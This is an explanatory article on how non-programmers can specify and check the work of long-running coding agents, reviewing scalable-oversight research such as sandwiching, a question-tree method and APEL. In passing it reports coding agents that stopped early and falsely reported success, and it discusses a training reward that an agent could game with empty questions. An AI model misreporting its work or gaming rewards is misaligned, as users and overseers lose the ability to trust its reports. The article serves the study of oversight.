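# How non-expert users can supervise long-running coding agents

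## What the user of a coding agent has to specify and check

A coding agent is an AI system that works towards a software goal over many steps, reading and editing files and running commands. Professional programmers use coding agents heavily, and so do people who have never written code and want a website, a booking system or a tool for their accounts. The user has to tell the agent what to build and judge what it has built. Both tasks get hard when the user does not understand software, or does not understand the field the software serves.

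A bakery owner might ask an agent for a website where customers can order cakes for collection. She can see whether the page looks right, and she knows her refund rules, which might be a full refund until two days before collection, half after that, and nothing for a cake with a name iced on it. But she can't tell from the page whether the backups of her orders work, or whether a stranger could read her customers' addresses and phone numbers.

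### Between the request and the result

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. Codex combines the user's message with standing instructions and a list of tools, and sends this prompt to a language model. The model returns either a closing message to the user or a request to use a tool, for instance to run a command. Codex carries out the request, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a closing message, and by then the agent may have made hundreds of tool calls. In Bolin's example, the closing message is a single line telling the user that the agent has added the requested file. A user who does not read code can judge the work only by that line and by how the resulting program runs.

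Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the same loop into gathering context, acting and verifying the results, and it describes several details that matter to the bakery owner. Because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, the agent replaces earlier conversation with a summary during a long session, and detailed instructions from the beginning may get lost. By the fifth hour, the model may no longer have access to a refund rule that she typed in the first. The agent also takes a snapshot of each file before editing it so that the user can undo the changes, but the snapshots do not cover databases or live sites. If the agent wipes the real orders, rewinding the session will not restore them. In recent versions, an automatic filter called a classifier reviews most actions by default and blocks the risky ones instead of asking the user. The owner therefore gets fewer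 questions about commands she does not understand, but also fewer chances to learn what the agent is about to do.

Building a cake-ordering site is a long-horizon task: it has many dependent steps, and an early mistake shapes much of the later work. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) attributes the difficulty of such tasks more to keeping the whole sequence coherent than to any single step. In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) assembled 20 long tasks on which agents' attempts averaged 27.2 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Current agents solved fewer than 30% of the tasks.

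*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tests coding agents on 69 tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 requests on one body of code. The agent has two to four hours for each request, and every request after the first starts from the code the agent left behind. An attempt counts as solved only if every step earns full credit. The strongest of the nine models tested, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded in 18.5% of its attempts, and 38 of the tasks were never solved by any model. Failing agents often stopped early and reported success, having checked their work only against their own expectations. A user who relies on the closing message may therefore be unable to tell a failed run from a successful one.

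Most people without programming knowledge work with agents in a style that the programmer Andrej Karpathy named "vibe coding" in February 2025. They describe the software they want in ordinary language and judge it by running it, without reading the code. Karpathy accepted every change unread and pasted error messages back without comment. When the model could not fix a bug, he worked around it or asked for random changes until it went away. He thought this tolerable for "throwaway weekend projects". *Vibe Coding* (2026), an entry on the software writer Martin Fowler's website, distinguishes it from "agentic programming", in which a model writes all the code but a programmer still reviews it. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2025) defines it a little more loosely, allowing "minimal review", and includes professionals who want a quick prototype. The bakery owner fits either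 definition, though she has no choice. Fowler's site recommends vibe coding for disposable software used by its author or a small group who accept the risks. Her case falls outside that recommendation because her customers have not accepted them.

### Domain knowledge and programming knowledge

The bakery owner has no programming knowledge, which is the ability to read, write and debug code. But she is an expert on bakeries and has a great deal of domain knowledge, which is the knowledge of the subject needed to judge the work. Here that means the refund rules, the allergens, and how many cakes the ovens can bake on a Saturday morning.

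A freelance programmer would be in the opposite position. They could quickly check whether the site stores passwords safely, but might approve a site that takes ninety orders for a morning when the ovens can bake only forty. A relative who sets up the site as a favour, knowing neither baking nor code, would miss both kinds of fault. Some requirements need both kinds of knowledge. To protect customer data properly, someone has to know which details the bakery needs to keep and for how long, and someone has to check whether the code keeps only those.

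Lack of programming knowledge makes it harder both to specify a program and to check it. Fawzy and colleagues cite an earlier study by Feldman and Anderson in which people with no programming training used AI tools to write code. The participants produced basic programs, but they had trouble putting what they wanted into a prompt and telling whether the code was correct.

### How an omission becomes a hidden fault

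Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) gave the name "supervision gap" to the difference between what an agent can carry out and what its user can specify and check. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, they split it into a specification gap, which arises when instructions leave out what the user needs, and a verification gap, which arises when the user cannot tell whether the result is right.

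Users leave things out of their instructions for different reasons. The bakery owner may not mention her refund rules because they are so familiar that she forgets other people don't know them. She does not mention backups because it has never occurred to her that a website needs them. If asked, she could explain the refund rules at once, but she probably couldn't say how often backups should run.

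Agents do not reliably fill these gaps. *Position* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which argues that research on coding agents has neglected their users, describes a "clarification spiral". The model starts building without working out the constraints that the user left unstated, and it guesses wrong. The user then rejects the result and adds requests, which the model misunderstands in new ways. In a spiral, the user at least notices that something is wrong. The omissions in *Context Before Code* (2026), an experience report on building two systems by vibe coding, are harder to notice because a site runs well without what was left out. The generated code usually lacked isolation rules, which keep one group of users away from another's data, and role checks, which control who may do what, unless the developers had asked for them. Two projects are thin evidence for how often this happens,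 but a bakery owner would not think to request either safeguard.

Wang and colleagues describe the verification gap with a measurable quantity, the expected agreement between the user's verdict on the output and the correct verdict. The bakery owner would almost always judge the layout correctly, and refunds too if she tried a few. Her verdict on data protection would carry little information, and it might lean towards yes simply because the page works. Automated tests don't solve this problem. Agents commonly write the tests along with the code, so the tests are not independent evidence, and somebody still has to check whether they capture what the user meant. According to Fawzy and colleagues, many vibe coders skip testing or ask the tool to do the checking.

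Wang and colleagues propose a companion measure for specification, the similarity between the task the user intends and the task as the agent interprets it. This measure is hard to apply to the users who need the most help, because it requires the user to have a complete task in mind. The bakery owner has no intention about backups for the agent's interpretation to match. She wants to avoid losing her orders, and someone with more knowledge would have to translate that into a requirement for backups.

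Over a long task, the gaps make each other worse. Suppose the owner never says that customers sometimes cancel one cake out of an order of three. The agent stores each order with a single price, then builds the payment page, confirmation emails and daily sales figures on top of that choice. All of it works, so the owner has no reason to ask about it. Months later, a customer wants the money back for one cake. Fixing this now means restructuring a live database and everything that reads from it, which the agent's file snapshots can't help with. The agent could have designed for partial cancellations if the owner had mentioned them, and even without that, she could have caught the choice on the first day if she had been able to read the code.

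*Architecture Without Architects* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) points out that coding agents routinely select frameworks and set up infrastructure, often within seconds, and that almost nobody reviews these choices as architectural decisions. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) reports a small experiment in which the model Sonnet 4.6 received a list of features and data fields with no guidance on architecture. In three trials, it built a working demo that covered every required function, with a flat and simple structure. The average judge score was 5.08, compared with 8.42 when the prompt also described the architecture.

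The scoring explains part of that difference. Scores fell most for following the architecture and the constraints, which the model could hardly have done without being told what they were. It matters more to the user that the demo worked either way, because she could not have told which version she had by trying it out. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) also starts from the premise that one early error compounds across many later steps, and adds that researchers have so far studied such failures mostly on shorter tasks. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the user and the agent have to clear up ambiguity early, before the model commits to a course that is hard to reverse.

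Programming knowledge alone does not close the gaps. Zhou and colleagues call the user's weakness "situational" because it comes from a shortage of time and mental effort as well as expertise. Spelling out every requirement of an ordering site would take days, even for someone who knew them all. Karpathy could read code, but he wrote that his vibe-coded projects grew beyond his usual comprehension and that he would have to read through them for a while to catch up. Agents also tend to give reviewers more to read than necessary. On SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of software repair tasks, Wang and colleagues found that the agents' changes were consistently longer than the reference solutions. An engineer with ten minutes to approve a week of agent work is in a somewhat similar position to the bakery owner. However, the engineer would know where to look first and could judge the work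 better with more time, whereas another week with the code would not help the bakery owner.

### Scalable oversight and sandwiching

AI safety researchers were working on a general form of this problem before coding agents became common. Scalable oversight covers methods that let people supervise AI systems on work they could not do or check unaided. The original concern was future systems that surpass people at most of the skills a task requires, so a human supervisor could no longer tell confidently which answers were good. Many of the proposed methods use AI to help with the supervision. In debate, for example, a model argues both for and against an answer, and a person judges the arguments. In self-critique, a model points out flaws that a person might have missed. However, the supervisor has no independent reason to trust the systems that provide this help.

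Such methods are hard to test, because if nobody can check the work, nobody can tell whether the supervision succeeded. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this called sandwiching. In one of the proposal's examples, people who cannot code would have to bring a coding model up to the standard set by software engineers. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a protocol with three roles. The non-experts understand the goal but lack some crucial skill or knowledge. The model has most of what the task requires but does not reliably apply it as the non-experts want. The experts can judge the work properly. The name refers to the model's ability being between that of the non-experts and that of the experts.

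The researchers first choose a task that fits this pattern. The non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model, using the aid being tested but no help from the experts, including anything the experts have written. They stop when they are convinced that they have succeeded. The experts then grade the result and compare it with what the model achieves under their own careful supervision. Afterwards, the researchers revise the aid and repeat the experiment. The comparison is essential because a poor result alone could mean either that the supervision was weak or that the model was not capable of the task.

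In the bakery's case, the owner would direct the agent with some aid until she was satisfied with the site. An engineer who had also learned her refund rules would then inspect it and compare it with a site the same agent had built under the engineer's direction. The difference would show how much worse the owner's site was because of what she didn't know, and a good aid would shrink that difference.

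In the first experiment by Bowman and colleagues, which is now dated and didn't involve coding or agents, people chatted with a 52-billion-parameter assistant and answered multiple-choice questions. One set of questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions that often require specialist knowledge. The other came from QuALITY, which asks about stories of some 5,000 words. Reading a story takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had five minutes. Five people worked on each set, answering 100 questions with the assistant and another 100 without it. The researchers excluded one person from each group who scored too high without the assistant (84% and 89%) to count as a non-expert.

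| Average accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Best result of the model alone | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 93.5% |

People with the assistant clearly beat both their own unaided score and the model's best score, but still fell well short of the experts. Their confidence also rose, from 54% to 80% on MMLU. When the researchers pooled participants' answers, only 81% of the MMLU answers with the group's maximum confidence, 99%, were correct. Participants sometimes accepted plausible but false claims because they knew too little about the subject to check them. The assistant improved people's answers but didn't give them a reliable sense of which ones to trust, and a bakery owner needs that sense when deciding whether to open her site to customers.

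Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment also left out parts of the protocol. Answer keys and published estimates stood in for experts, so there was no comparison with a model supervised by experts. The participants saw the correct answer after each question, feedback that the owner of a new website does not get. The "expert" figure for QuALITY came from readers without a time limit, and the non-experts were competent readers who had only five minutes.

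Researchers have since proposed four ways to make up for what the user doesn't know: questioning the user before the agent starts work, letting the user judge what a program does instead of its code, showing the user plans and intermediate results, and having other agents check the work while the user keeps the final decision. They disagree about whether the user's knowledge still determines the result, whether users notice faults and act on them, and whether the available tests measure supervision by non-experts at all.

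## Questioning the user before the agent starts work

Zhou and colleagues want to help the user before the agent starts work, because early mistakes in a long task are hard to undo. They point out that most methods of scalable oversight, such as critique and debate, help a person judge an output that already exists. Their alternative is a conversation that draws out what the user wants and turns it into a specification.

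They consider an ordinary chat inadequate because it leaves the hard part to the user. If an agent asks "What are your initial ideas?", she has to come up with the specification herself, and if it asks which technical standards to support, she needs knowledge she doesn't have. Their agent offers her choices because comparing options takes less effort than writing requirements.

Experiments on timing support part of this argument. For *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), researchers at PricewaterhouseCoopers gave agents incomplete instructions for long tasks, then supplied the missing information at different points in more than 6,000 runs. Agents that received an early clarification of the goal had a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. The same clarification brought almost no benefit once an agent had done 10% of the work. Clarifying the input, the material the agent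 works on, helped until about halfway through. After the midpoint, agents that received a clarification of any kind did worse than if they had never asked. The bakery owner could perhaps send her price list on the second day, but she has to say at the start that customers will collect their cakes.

### A conversation organised as a tree

Scalable Interactive Oversight, a method by Zhou and colleagues, produces a requirements document that states what a product must do. A coding agent then builds the software from that document.

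The method starts with a request of one or two sentences, which a language model expands into a tree of topics under five fixed headings: product overview, core functions, non-functional requirements (qualities such as speed and security), user experience design and business rules. Each heading divides into narrower topics, and the last topics on each branch, called leaves, list the features to settle. In one example, a news website, core functions included content management, which divided into writing, review and publishing. The publishing leaf listed features such as scheduled publication.

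The agent goes through the tree depth-first, following each branch to its end before starting the next. At each leaf, it discusses only that topic. Its instructions are to ask questions that the user can answer by choosing or ranking, and to explain technical decisions in everyday words. It does not have to ask when the requirement is already clear or when it knows the best option.

The user can also answer "DontKnow" when a question is beyond her understanding, and the agent should then explain further. If the question is outside her concerns, she can answer "DontCare", and the agent should drop the point or approach it from another angle. She rates her confidence in each answer from 0 to 1, and the agent should give more guidance when the rating is low.

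When the agent finishes a topic, it writes a short specification of what the user decided and adds it to a running summary of her preferences. A model then compares this summary with the rest of the tree. It can add topics and delete or rewrite unfinished ones, but it must not change finished topics, and it may change the five main headings only if the user asks. The conversation ends when no open topics remain. Finally, a model merges the specifications into the requirements document, with instructions not to omit anything or add features of its own.

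Suppose the bakery owner types that she wants a website where customers can order cakes for collection. Under core functions, the agent reaches a leaf about changes to orders and asks what should happen when a customer who has ordered three cakes wants to cancel one. The options are to let the customer cancel that cake online and get its price back, cancel the whole order, or phone the shop. She picks the first, with a confidence of 0.9. The agent then asks how refunds should depend on the date. It offers a few common schemes and an "other" field, where she types her rule about cakes with a name iced on them. The summary now records that every cake in an order needs its own price and refund status. The model then revises the tree, adding a topic on personalised cakes and deleting one on delivery tracking, since customers collect their orders.

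Later, under non-functional requirements, the agent reaches a leaf about protecting data. It asks whether she prefers full or incremental backups, and she answers "DontKnow". The agent then asks how many orders she could accept losing if the site broke down on a Friday evening. She can choose none, the last hour's or the last day's. She chooses none, and the agent writes down a requirement to copy every order to a second location as it comes in.

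The question about cancelled cakes gets the owner to state a rule she knew but had not mentioned. The question about lost orders does the harder job of turning a worry she could express into a requirement she could not have written.

Ready-made options can also lead a user away from what she wants, because if they all look sensible she may not notice that one is missing. In the conversation about the news website, the agent asked where the site should invest most, and offered data journalism, investigations, expert analysis and comparisons between countries. The user chose data journalism, with a confidence of 0.9, and the summary made it the site's core focus. The real website behind this example also treats its fact-checking service as a core competitive advantage, but the agent did not offer fact-checking as an option. Fact-checking did appear elsewhere in the tree, as a feature under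 content review, so the agent may have come back to it.

### The hidden target and the simulated user

To test the method, Zhou and colleagues collected interface elements and public descriptions from real websites. A language model used these to write a requirements document for each site, leaving out low-level technical details. This document stood in for what the user really wanted. The researchers also generated a short request for each site, such as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform". The questioning agent saw only the request and had to recover as much of the hidden document as it could. The main test used 37 such cases.

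A language model broke each hidden document into atomic requirements, each describing a single feature. The alignment score of a new document D is the share of these requirements that it meets:

alignment score(D) = (1/|R|) × Σ 1[requirement rᵢ satisfied in D]

Here R is the set of requirements, |R| is their number, and the bracket equals 1 if D satisfies the requirement and 0 otherwise. The judge's instructions also allowed half a point for a requirement that the document mentioned in too little detail. The researchers scored documents instead of finished software because reviewing code takes more expertise, and because a programming error could make it look as if the agent had misunderstood the user.

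The score has no penalty for features that the user does not want. A document listing every feature a bakery site could have would score well, even if the owner would have to pay for and maintain many features without using them. In one example, the user picked Alipay from three payment methods, but the final document listed five, including payment after delivery in some areas. Zhou and colleagues present this as balancing the user's preference with expertise, but a shop owner might not want to reconcile five kinds of payment every evening.

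The judge was the language model Qwen3-235B. On 80 evaluations, its agreement rate was 0.874 with GPT-5 and 0.897 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Human annotators found only 0.5% of the atomic requirements unreasonable. These checks suggest that the requirements were sensible and that other models would have graded similarly, but they don't show that people would have given the documents the same scores.

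A language model played the user and answered the questions. Its instructions described an entrepreneur who cannot write code and understands technology at roughly high-school level. It had the entire hidden document, from which it had to answer, and had to say "DontCare" if a question went beyond it. The researchers chose DeepSeek-R1 for this role because GPT-5 and Claude failed to play a non-expert who admits to not knowing or not caring.

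On 272 unfinished dialogues, human annotators agreed with each other at a rate of 0.722, and DeepSeek-R1, acting as the simulated user, agreed with them at a rate of 0.677. These rates are not directly comparable, because the simulated user was scored only against answers the annotators had agreed on, which came from the clearer cases. Even in those cases, it answered differently about one time in three.

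### How much the questions helped

Zhou and colleagues compared the question tree with two alternatives. In one, a coding agent wrote the requirements document directly from the short request. In the other, a model first held a free-form dialogue with the same simulated user.

| Average alignment score | No dialogue | Free-form dialogue | Question tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (no dialogue: Codex) | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
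| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (no dialogue: Claude Code) | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (no dialogue: Gemini CLI) | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The tree had the highest average with every model. The paper's headline improvement of 54% is over free-form dialogue on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the lowest score in the table. The gain over Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, is about 19%. With GPT-5, the tree scored 39% higher than Codex, but with Claude Sonnet 4.5 it scored only about 3.5% higher than Claude Code, which could be chance with 37 cases. On user experience design, Claude Code scored slightly higher without the questions, 0.511 against 0.500. Claude Code's first guess covered about 60% of the requirements, so there was less for the questions to add.

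With Claude and Gemini, free-form dialogue produced worse documents than no dialogue at all. The quality of the questions may explain some of this. *From Chat to Interview* (2026), which develops a more structured way to interview users, reports that free-form chat with a language model often fails to bring out implicit requirements and tends to start with generic questions. But free-form dialogue was also at a disadvantage because the simulated user was instructed to answer without additional explanation, which loses much more information when the question is open than when it is multiple-choice. A real bakery owner, asked for her initial ideas, might talk for ten minutes and mention the refund rules, the allergens and the Saturday rush.

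The coding agents without dialogue were restricted to a single request each and ran with automatic approval, because the researchers could not simulate a longer conversation inside these tools. In ordinary use, Claude Code can ask clarifying questions, though *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) describes it as doing so only sporadically.

To find out which part of the method mattered, Zhou and colleagues added its components one at a time, using GPT-5 and only the first two parts of the document. For core functions, free-form dialogue scored 0.576, and closed questions raised this to 0.623. Adding the running summary and the revision of the tree raised it to 0.740 when a smaller model, o4-mini, revised the tree, and to 0.764 when GPT-5 did. Keeping track of earlier answers thus seems to have helped more than making each answer easy. However, the free-form score is doubtful,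 because the main results list it as 0.676 for the same dialogue and core functions. If 0.676 is correct, closed questions alone did worse than free-form dialogue, and the whole gain came from the summary and the revision of the tree.

Because the bakery owner needs a good website more than a good document, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 build complete sites, some from documents written without dialogue and others from documents produced with the question tree. A model judge scored the sites at 0.338 without the questions and 0.656 with them. Human judges, who scored only the sites that deployed successfully, gave 0.453 and 0.520. The gain was 0.319 in the model's scores and 0.067 in the human scores, about a fifth as much. Some of the difference may come from people scoring only working sites. The model judge may also have credited features in the code that a person could not find or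 use on the page. The smaller human figure is the better guide because the bakery's customers would be in the same position as the human judges.

The researchers tested the method with only one real user, a non-expert they hired to work with GPT-5 on 10 cases, again from requirements they supplied. The alignment score rose as the conversation went on, and the user reported that the system allowed detailed and in-depth control. These results are encouraging but limited, because the user did not try another method for comparison, and a document usually covers more requirements as the user answers more questions.

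### Training the agent to ask better questions

Zhou and colleagues also used the conversations to train the questioning agent by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, receives a score called a reward, and shifts towards behaviour that scores higher. They started with a fairly small model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, fine-tuned it on 700 examples, and ran the reinforcement learning on only the first two parts of the requirements document.

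The simplest reward needs no expert. For the conversation S about one topic, it is

user reward(S) = −(number of "DontCare" answers in S) / (number of answers in S)

The best value is 0, when the user never says "DontCare", and the worst is −1. A company could in principle collect this signal from customers while they use the product.

A fuller version adds two rewards that depend on the hidden document. The outcome reward is the alignment score of the final document. The progressive reward is 1 if a model judge finds that the latest topic improved the coverage of the target requirements, and 0 if it did not. For a tree with n topics, the total is

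total reward = (1/n) × Σ (progressive reward + user reward) + 0.5 × outcome reward

The researchers tested the trained agent in two setups. In the first, which they had also used for training, o4-mini revised the tree and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the document. In the second, GPT-5 did both.

| Average alignment score | Training setup | GPT-5 setup |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.527 | 0.616 |
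| User reward | 0.536 | 0.629 |
| User and expert rewards | 0.559 | 0.659 |

In the GPT-5 setup, the small model trained with both kinds of reward scored close to the 0.670 that GPT-5 reached when it asked the questions itself. The user reward alone added only about 0.01. On the three parts of the document left out of training, the user reward alone lowered the average score from 0.500 to 0.487 in the training setup, but raised it slightly in the GPT-5 setup. So most of the improvement depended on the expert rewards, which require someone to know the right answer already.

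An agent could also earn the full user reward by asking empty questions. If it asks the bakery owner only whether customers should be able to order cakes, she will not say "DontCare". "DontKnow" carries no penalty either, so the formula does not discourage questions that are too technical. During training the conversations became shorter, which Zhou and colleagues interpret as greater efficiency. The alignment score rose at the same time, so the agent cannot have been asking only empty questions. The progressive reward also discourages such questions, because it gives the agent no credit for answers that add no new information.

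The larger problem is that a real person may answer "DontCare" for different reasons than the simulated user does. The simulated user gives that answer when a question goes beyond the hidden document, so every "DontCare" means the agent has asked about something outside the target. The bakery owner may say it about backups because she has never lost any data. An agent that learned from her answers would also stop asking the next bakery owner about backups, even though such users most need prompting on subjects like this.

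Other researchers have seen a model fall into easy questions and designed a reward to prevent it. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, trained a small model called CLARITI to ask about incomplete bug reports before a coding agent attempts the repair. Without a check for redundancy, the model asked for facts that the report already contained, for instance the exit code of a build when the report had just given it. Their reward is the average of four scores:

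- the share of questions that the report does not already answer
- the share that are neither generic nor repetitive
- the share that the user could plausibly answer
- the importance of the information to a successful repair.

A set of questions that fails one of the checks gets no reward, so the model can't make up for redundant questions by asking ones that are easy to answer.

Given 250 incomplete bug reports, the coding agent repaired 22.4% of the bugs without asking anything. It repaired 36.8% when CLARITI first asked an average of 3.0 questions, 35.6% when GPT-5 asked an average of 5.1, and 41.6% when it had the complete reports. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed the score for answerable questions from CLARITI's training, the repair rate fell to 24.4%, barely better than not asking. When they removed the score for importance instead, it fell to 32.0%.

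The researchers' simulated users had full reports written for software projects, so a question that counted as answerable in the study might still baffle a bakery owner. The importance score would help her most. The researchers derived it by measuring which kinds of missing information were associated with failed repairs, independently of what users cared about. A similar score for websites could keep a question about backups on the list even if many owners dismissed it.

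### Whether the documents are "expert-level"

Zhou and colleagues write that their method lets non-experts produce "expert-level" requirements documents. Testing this claim requires the expert-supervised half of a sandwiching experiment, which the researchers describe but did not run. They used the hidden document instead of an expert as the upper limit, so their best average score, 0.670, can only be compared with a perfect 1. That score leaves a third of the requirements unmet. An experienced product manager questioning the same simulated user might have scored 0.7, which would support the claim, or 0.95, which would undermine it.

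The sessions with the real user give a better idea of what such a document contains. In one, the request was for a tool that monitors how fast a website loads around the world. The user answered "recommended" to two of three questions, accepting whatever the agent proposed. The resulting document included the dashboards and historical trends, but it lacked two things the hidden document required: a way for other programs to access the data and a command-line tool for technical staff. A non-expert would be unlikely to think of these, and the agent did not supply them.

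For a university website, the agent supplied much more. The document required encrypted storage, access rights based on a person's role, and backups at least every 24 hours, although the published part of the conversation was about priorities, trust and how to organise the content. The bakery owner would benefit from defaults like these, but she still couldn't tell whether daily backups are frequent enough for a shop that takes most of its orders on Friday evening.

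A more basic limit is that the simulated user already had a complete set of requirements. The experiment therefore tested whether questions can bring out requirements that the user knows but hasn't mentioned. The owner knows her refund rules but doesn't know that she needs backups, and a target document without low-level technical details contains few requirements like backups.

*Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026) notes that a simulated user whose answers match a requirements document is not necessarily realistic, because real people differ in how much they disclose and sometimes change their minds. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 human participants and found that the simulators were excessively cooperative and made agents look more successful than they were with people.

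Zhou and colleagues warn that the running summary can amplify an early misunderstanding, so that the system settles on a wrong objective "in a stable but undesirable way". Suppose the bakery owner ranks regular customers above new ones because she is thinking of the people she knows by name. The model deletes the topic of ordering without an account, and its later questions about payment and order history all assume that customers have one. None of these questions prompts her to correct the mistake, and the model cannot reopen finished topics. For this and other reasons, the researchers do not intend the method for safety-critical software.

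### Results with newer models

The models in these experiments are now more than a year old. The paper was published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026 under a new title, *Steering LLMs to Assist Humans via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, but its abstract repeats the 54% figure and the claim of expert-level documents. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test with current models, using 100 tasks built from real jobs on the freelance platform Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The coding agent receives an incomplete request and questions a simulated client until it decides it knows enough. It then builds the software without further help, and a task counts as solved only if the software passes every test. The best of nine models, GPT-6 Astra, solved 67%.

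Li and colleagues measured how much asking questions helped two cheaper models. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 6% of the tasks without asking anything, 49% after asking questions, and 75% when it had the complete requirements from the start. GLM-5.3 Flash solved 5%, 39% and 71% under the same conditions. Questions therefore closed 62% of the gap between asking nothing and having the complete requirements for GPT-5.6 Luna, and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash.

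These agents asked free-form questions without any tree, yet they gained far more than free-form dialogue did in the earlier experiments. Newer models probably ask better questions, but asking also helps more on these tests. Software passes only if it takes its input and returns its output in an agreed form, which an agent can hardly guess but the simulated client can state exactly. In one task, the requirements even specified which type of error the program should raise when it receives malformed data, a detail no bakery owner would think to specify. The client also had help from a supervising model, which requested changes to its replies to 561 of 4,418 questions. In 46% of those cases, a wrong reply became a right one.

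The agents could ask unlimited questions but tended to stop early. When they began to build, they had fully uncovered an average of only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. This supports using something like the question tree, which requires the agent to address every topic before it can stop, although Li and colleagues did not test one.

Li and colleagues tested whether agents should finish asking questions before they start coding. When the two cheaper models could alternate between questions and coding, their success rates fell from 49% to 26% and from 39% to 13%. The models also understood the requirements less well at the end, even though they had more chances to ask. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents confused outdated assumptions with current requirements as new answers came in. Stronger models may cope better.

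Human clients, however, do not state all their requirements at the beginning. In the original conversations between clients and freelancers, 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the exchange, and the rest later. The timestamps don't show when the freelancers started to code, so some of the late requirements may have been answers to late questions. Others may be needs that a client recognises only after trying a working program.

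## Letting the user judge what a program does instead of its code

Someone who cannot read code can often still say which result is right. Several research groups have therefore built systems that write candidate programs for the same request, look for a case in which the programs behave differently, and ask the user which outcome she wants. The bakery owner would see an order, a cancellation and the amounts that the twelve versions of the refund code would pay back, and she would pick an amount without having to compare the code.

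The question tree of Zhou and colleagues also offers choices, but before any code exists, so a model has to predict which choices matter. A system with candidate programs can test this by running them.

### Choosing an output from a small database

The approach grew out of programming by example, in which a user shows the software a few inputs with the right outputs and the software searches for a program that fits them. A few examples are rarely enough to identify the program the user wants. *Information-theoretic User Interaction* (Tiwari, Radhakrishna et al., 2020) cites an estimate that up to 10²⁰ programs in a typical language for transforming data can fit a single example. In the paper's method, the software therefore chooses the next example, asking the user about the input whose output it is least able to predict. Planning the shortest series of questions is computationally intractable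 in general, so the software picks one question at a time.

In *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to programs written by a language model and tested it on people who could not program. Their system, APEL, turns a request such as "How old is the youngest person" into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. The candidate queries came from Codex, an early OpenAI model, not the later coding agent of the same name. APEL discards the queries that do not run and groups those that give identical results on 1,000 random databases. It keeps the 16 largest groups and uses each group's share of the sample as its starting probability of being correct.

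APEL then needs a database on which the candidates disagree. It generates many large random ones, keeps the most informative, and deletes records bit by bit until at most 30 are left. It measures how informative a database i is by the expected drop in uncertainty:

information gain(i) = H(before the answer) − expected H(after the answer)

Here H is the entropy of the probabilities, which is high when many candidates are about equally likely and 0 when only one is possible. If all the likely candidates return the same output, the answer doesn't help APEL choose between them, and the gain is 0.

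One request in the study asked for the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. A plausible but wrong query lists the first names of dog owners and of cat owners, then returns the names on both lists. Even an expert could overlook the mistake in the code. APEL can expose it with a tiny database in which Alice Jones owns a dog and Alice Smith owns a cat. The wrong query returns "Alice", and anyone can see that neither Alice has both pets.

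The person sees the request, the database and up to six different outputs, along with "none of the above". After each choice, APEL updates the probability of every candidate s by Bayes' rule:

new probability of s ∝ old probability of s × probability of this choice if s is right

For the second factor, Zhong and colleagues initially assumed that people choose correctly 70% of the time and otherwise at random. They later estimated separate error rates for each person and subject area. Because these estimates allow for mistakes, a wrong choice makes the right query less likely but doesn't rule it out, and later answers can make it more likely again.

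Eleven university students worked through 240 requests from Spider, a collection of database questions. None of them was studying for a computer science degree, and none had used SQL. APEL asked each student an average of 1.84 questions per request, using databases with about eight records.

| Requests with the right query | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extra hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex alone | 78% | 65% | 43% | 36% | 59% |
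| Original expert annotators | 93% | 78% | 63% | 50% | 75% |
| Non-programmers with APEL | 83% | 80% | 73% | 47% | 75% |
| Right query among the candidates | 91% | 91% | 92% | 69% | 88% |

The students matched the experts overall and beat them on the hard requests. Many of the experts' mistakes involved cases that people easily overlook when writing a query but can readily judge from its result. For example, the experts' query for the youngest person returned only one name even when two people tied for youngest.

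The comparison somewhat favours the students. The experts wrote their queries without a list of candidates, and they preferred short, plausible queries to make learning easier for the models of the time, most of which performed poorly. Two of the researchers set the standard for correctness by answering APEL's questions themselves, which led them to correct 61 of the 240 expert queries. APEL also pooled the choices of 2.5 students per request on average, so students could outvote each other's mistakes. The bakery owner would choose alone, and individual students' choices were right only 72% of the time.

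The students' complaints also matter for a longer project. Some found the work boring and would not have wanted to do it again. A few questions required tedious arithmetic, such as adding 170,115 and 50,456. Others had no clear answer. One request asked how many friends Kyle has, but the database contained two students named Kyle, and some students spent a long time guessing what the request meant. The bakery owner would at least know what she meant, because she would be judging her own request.

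### Questions about a whole class of cases

Concrete examples can be laborious to judge. If a program should blur every face in a photo except the user's, the most informative photo may show a crowd, and the user has to mark each face correctly. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents Socrates, a tool that describes a type of case and offers a few possible outcomes for the user to choose from. For a program that summarises a table, the case might be that several rows belong to the same user, and the outcomes might be one row per user, one row per user and date, or every original row.

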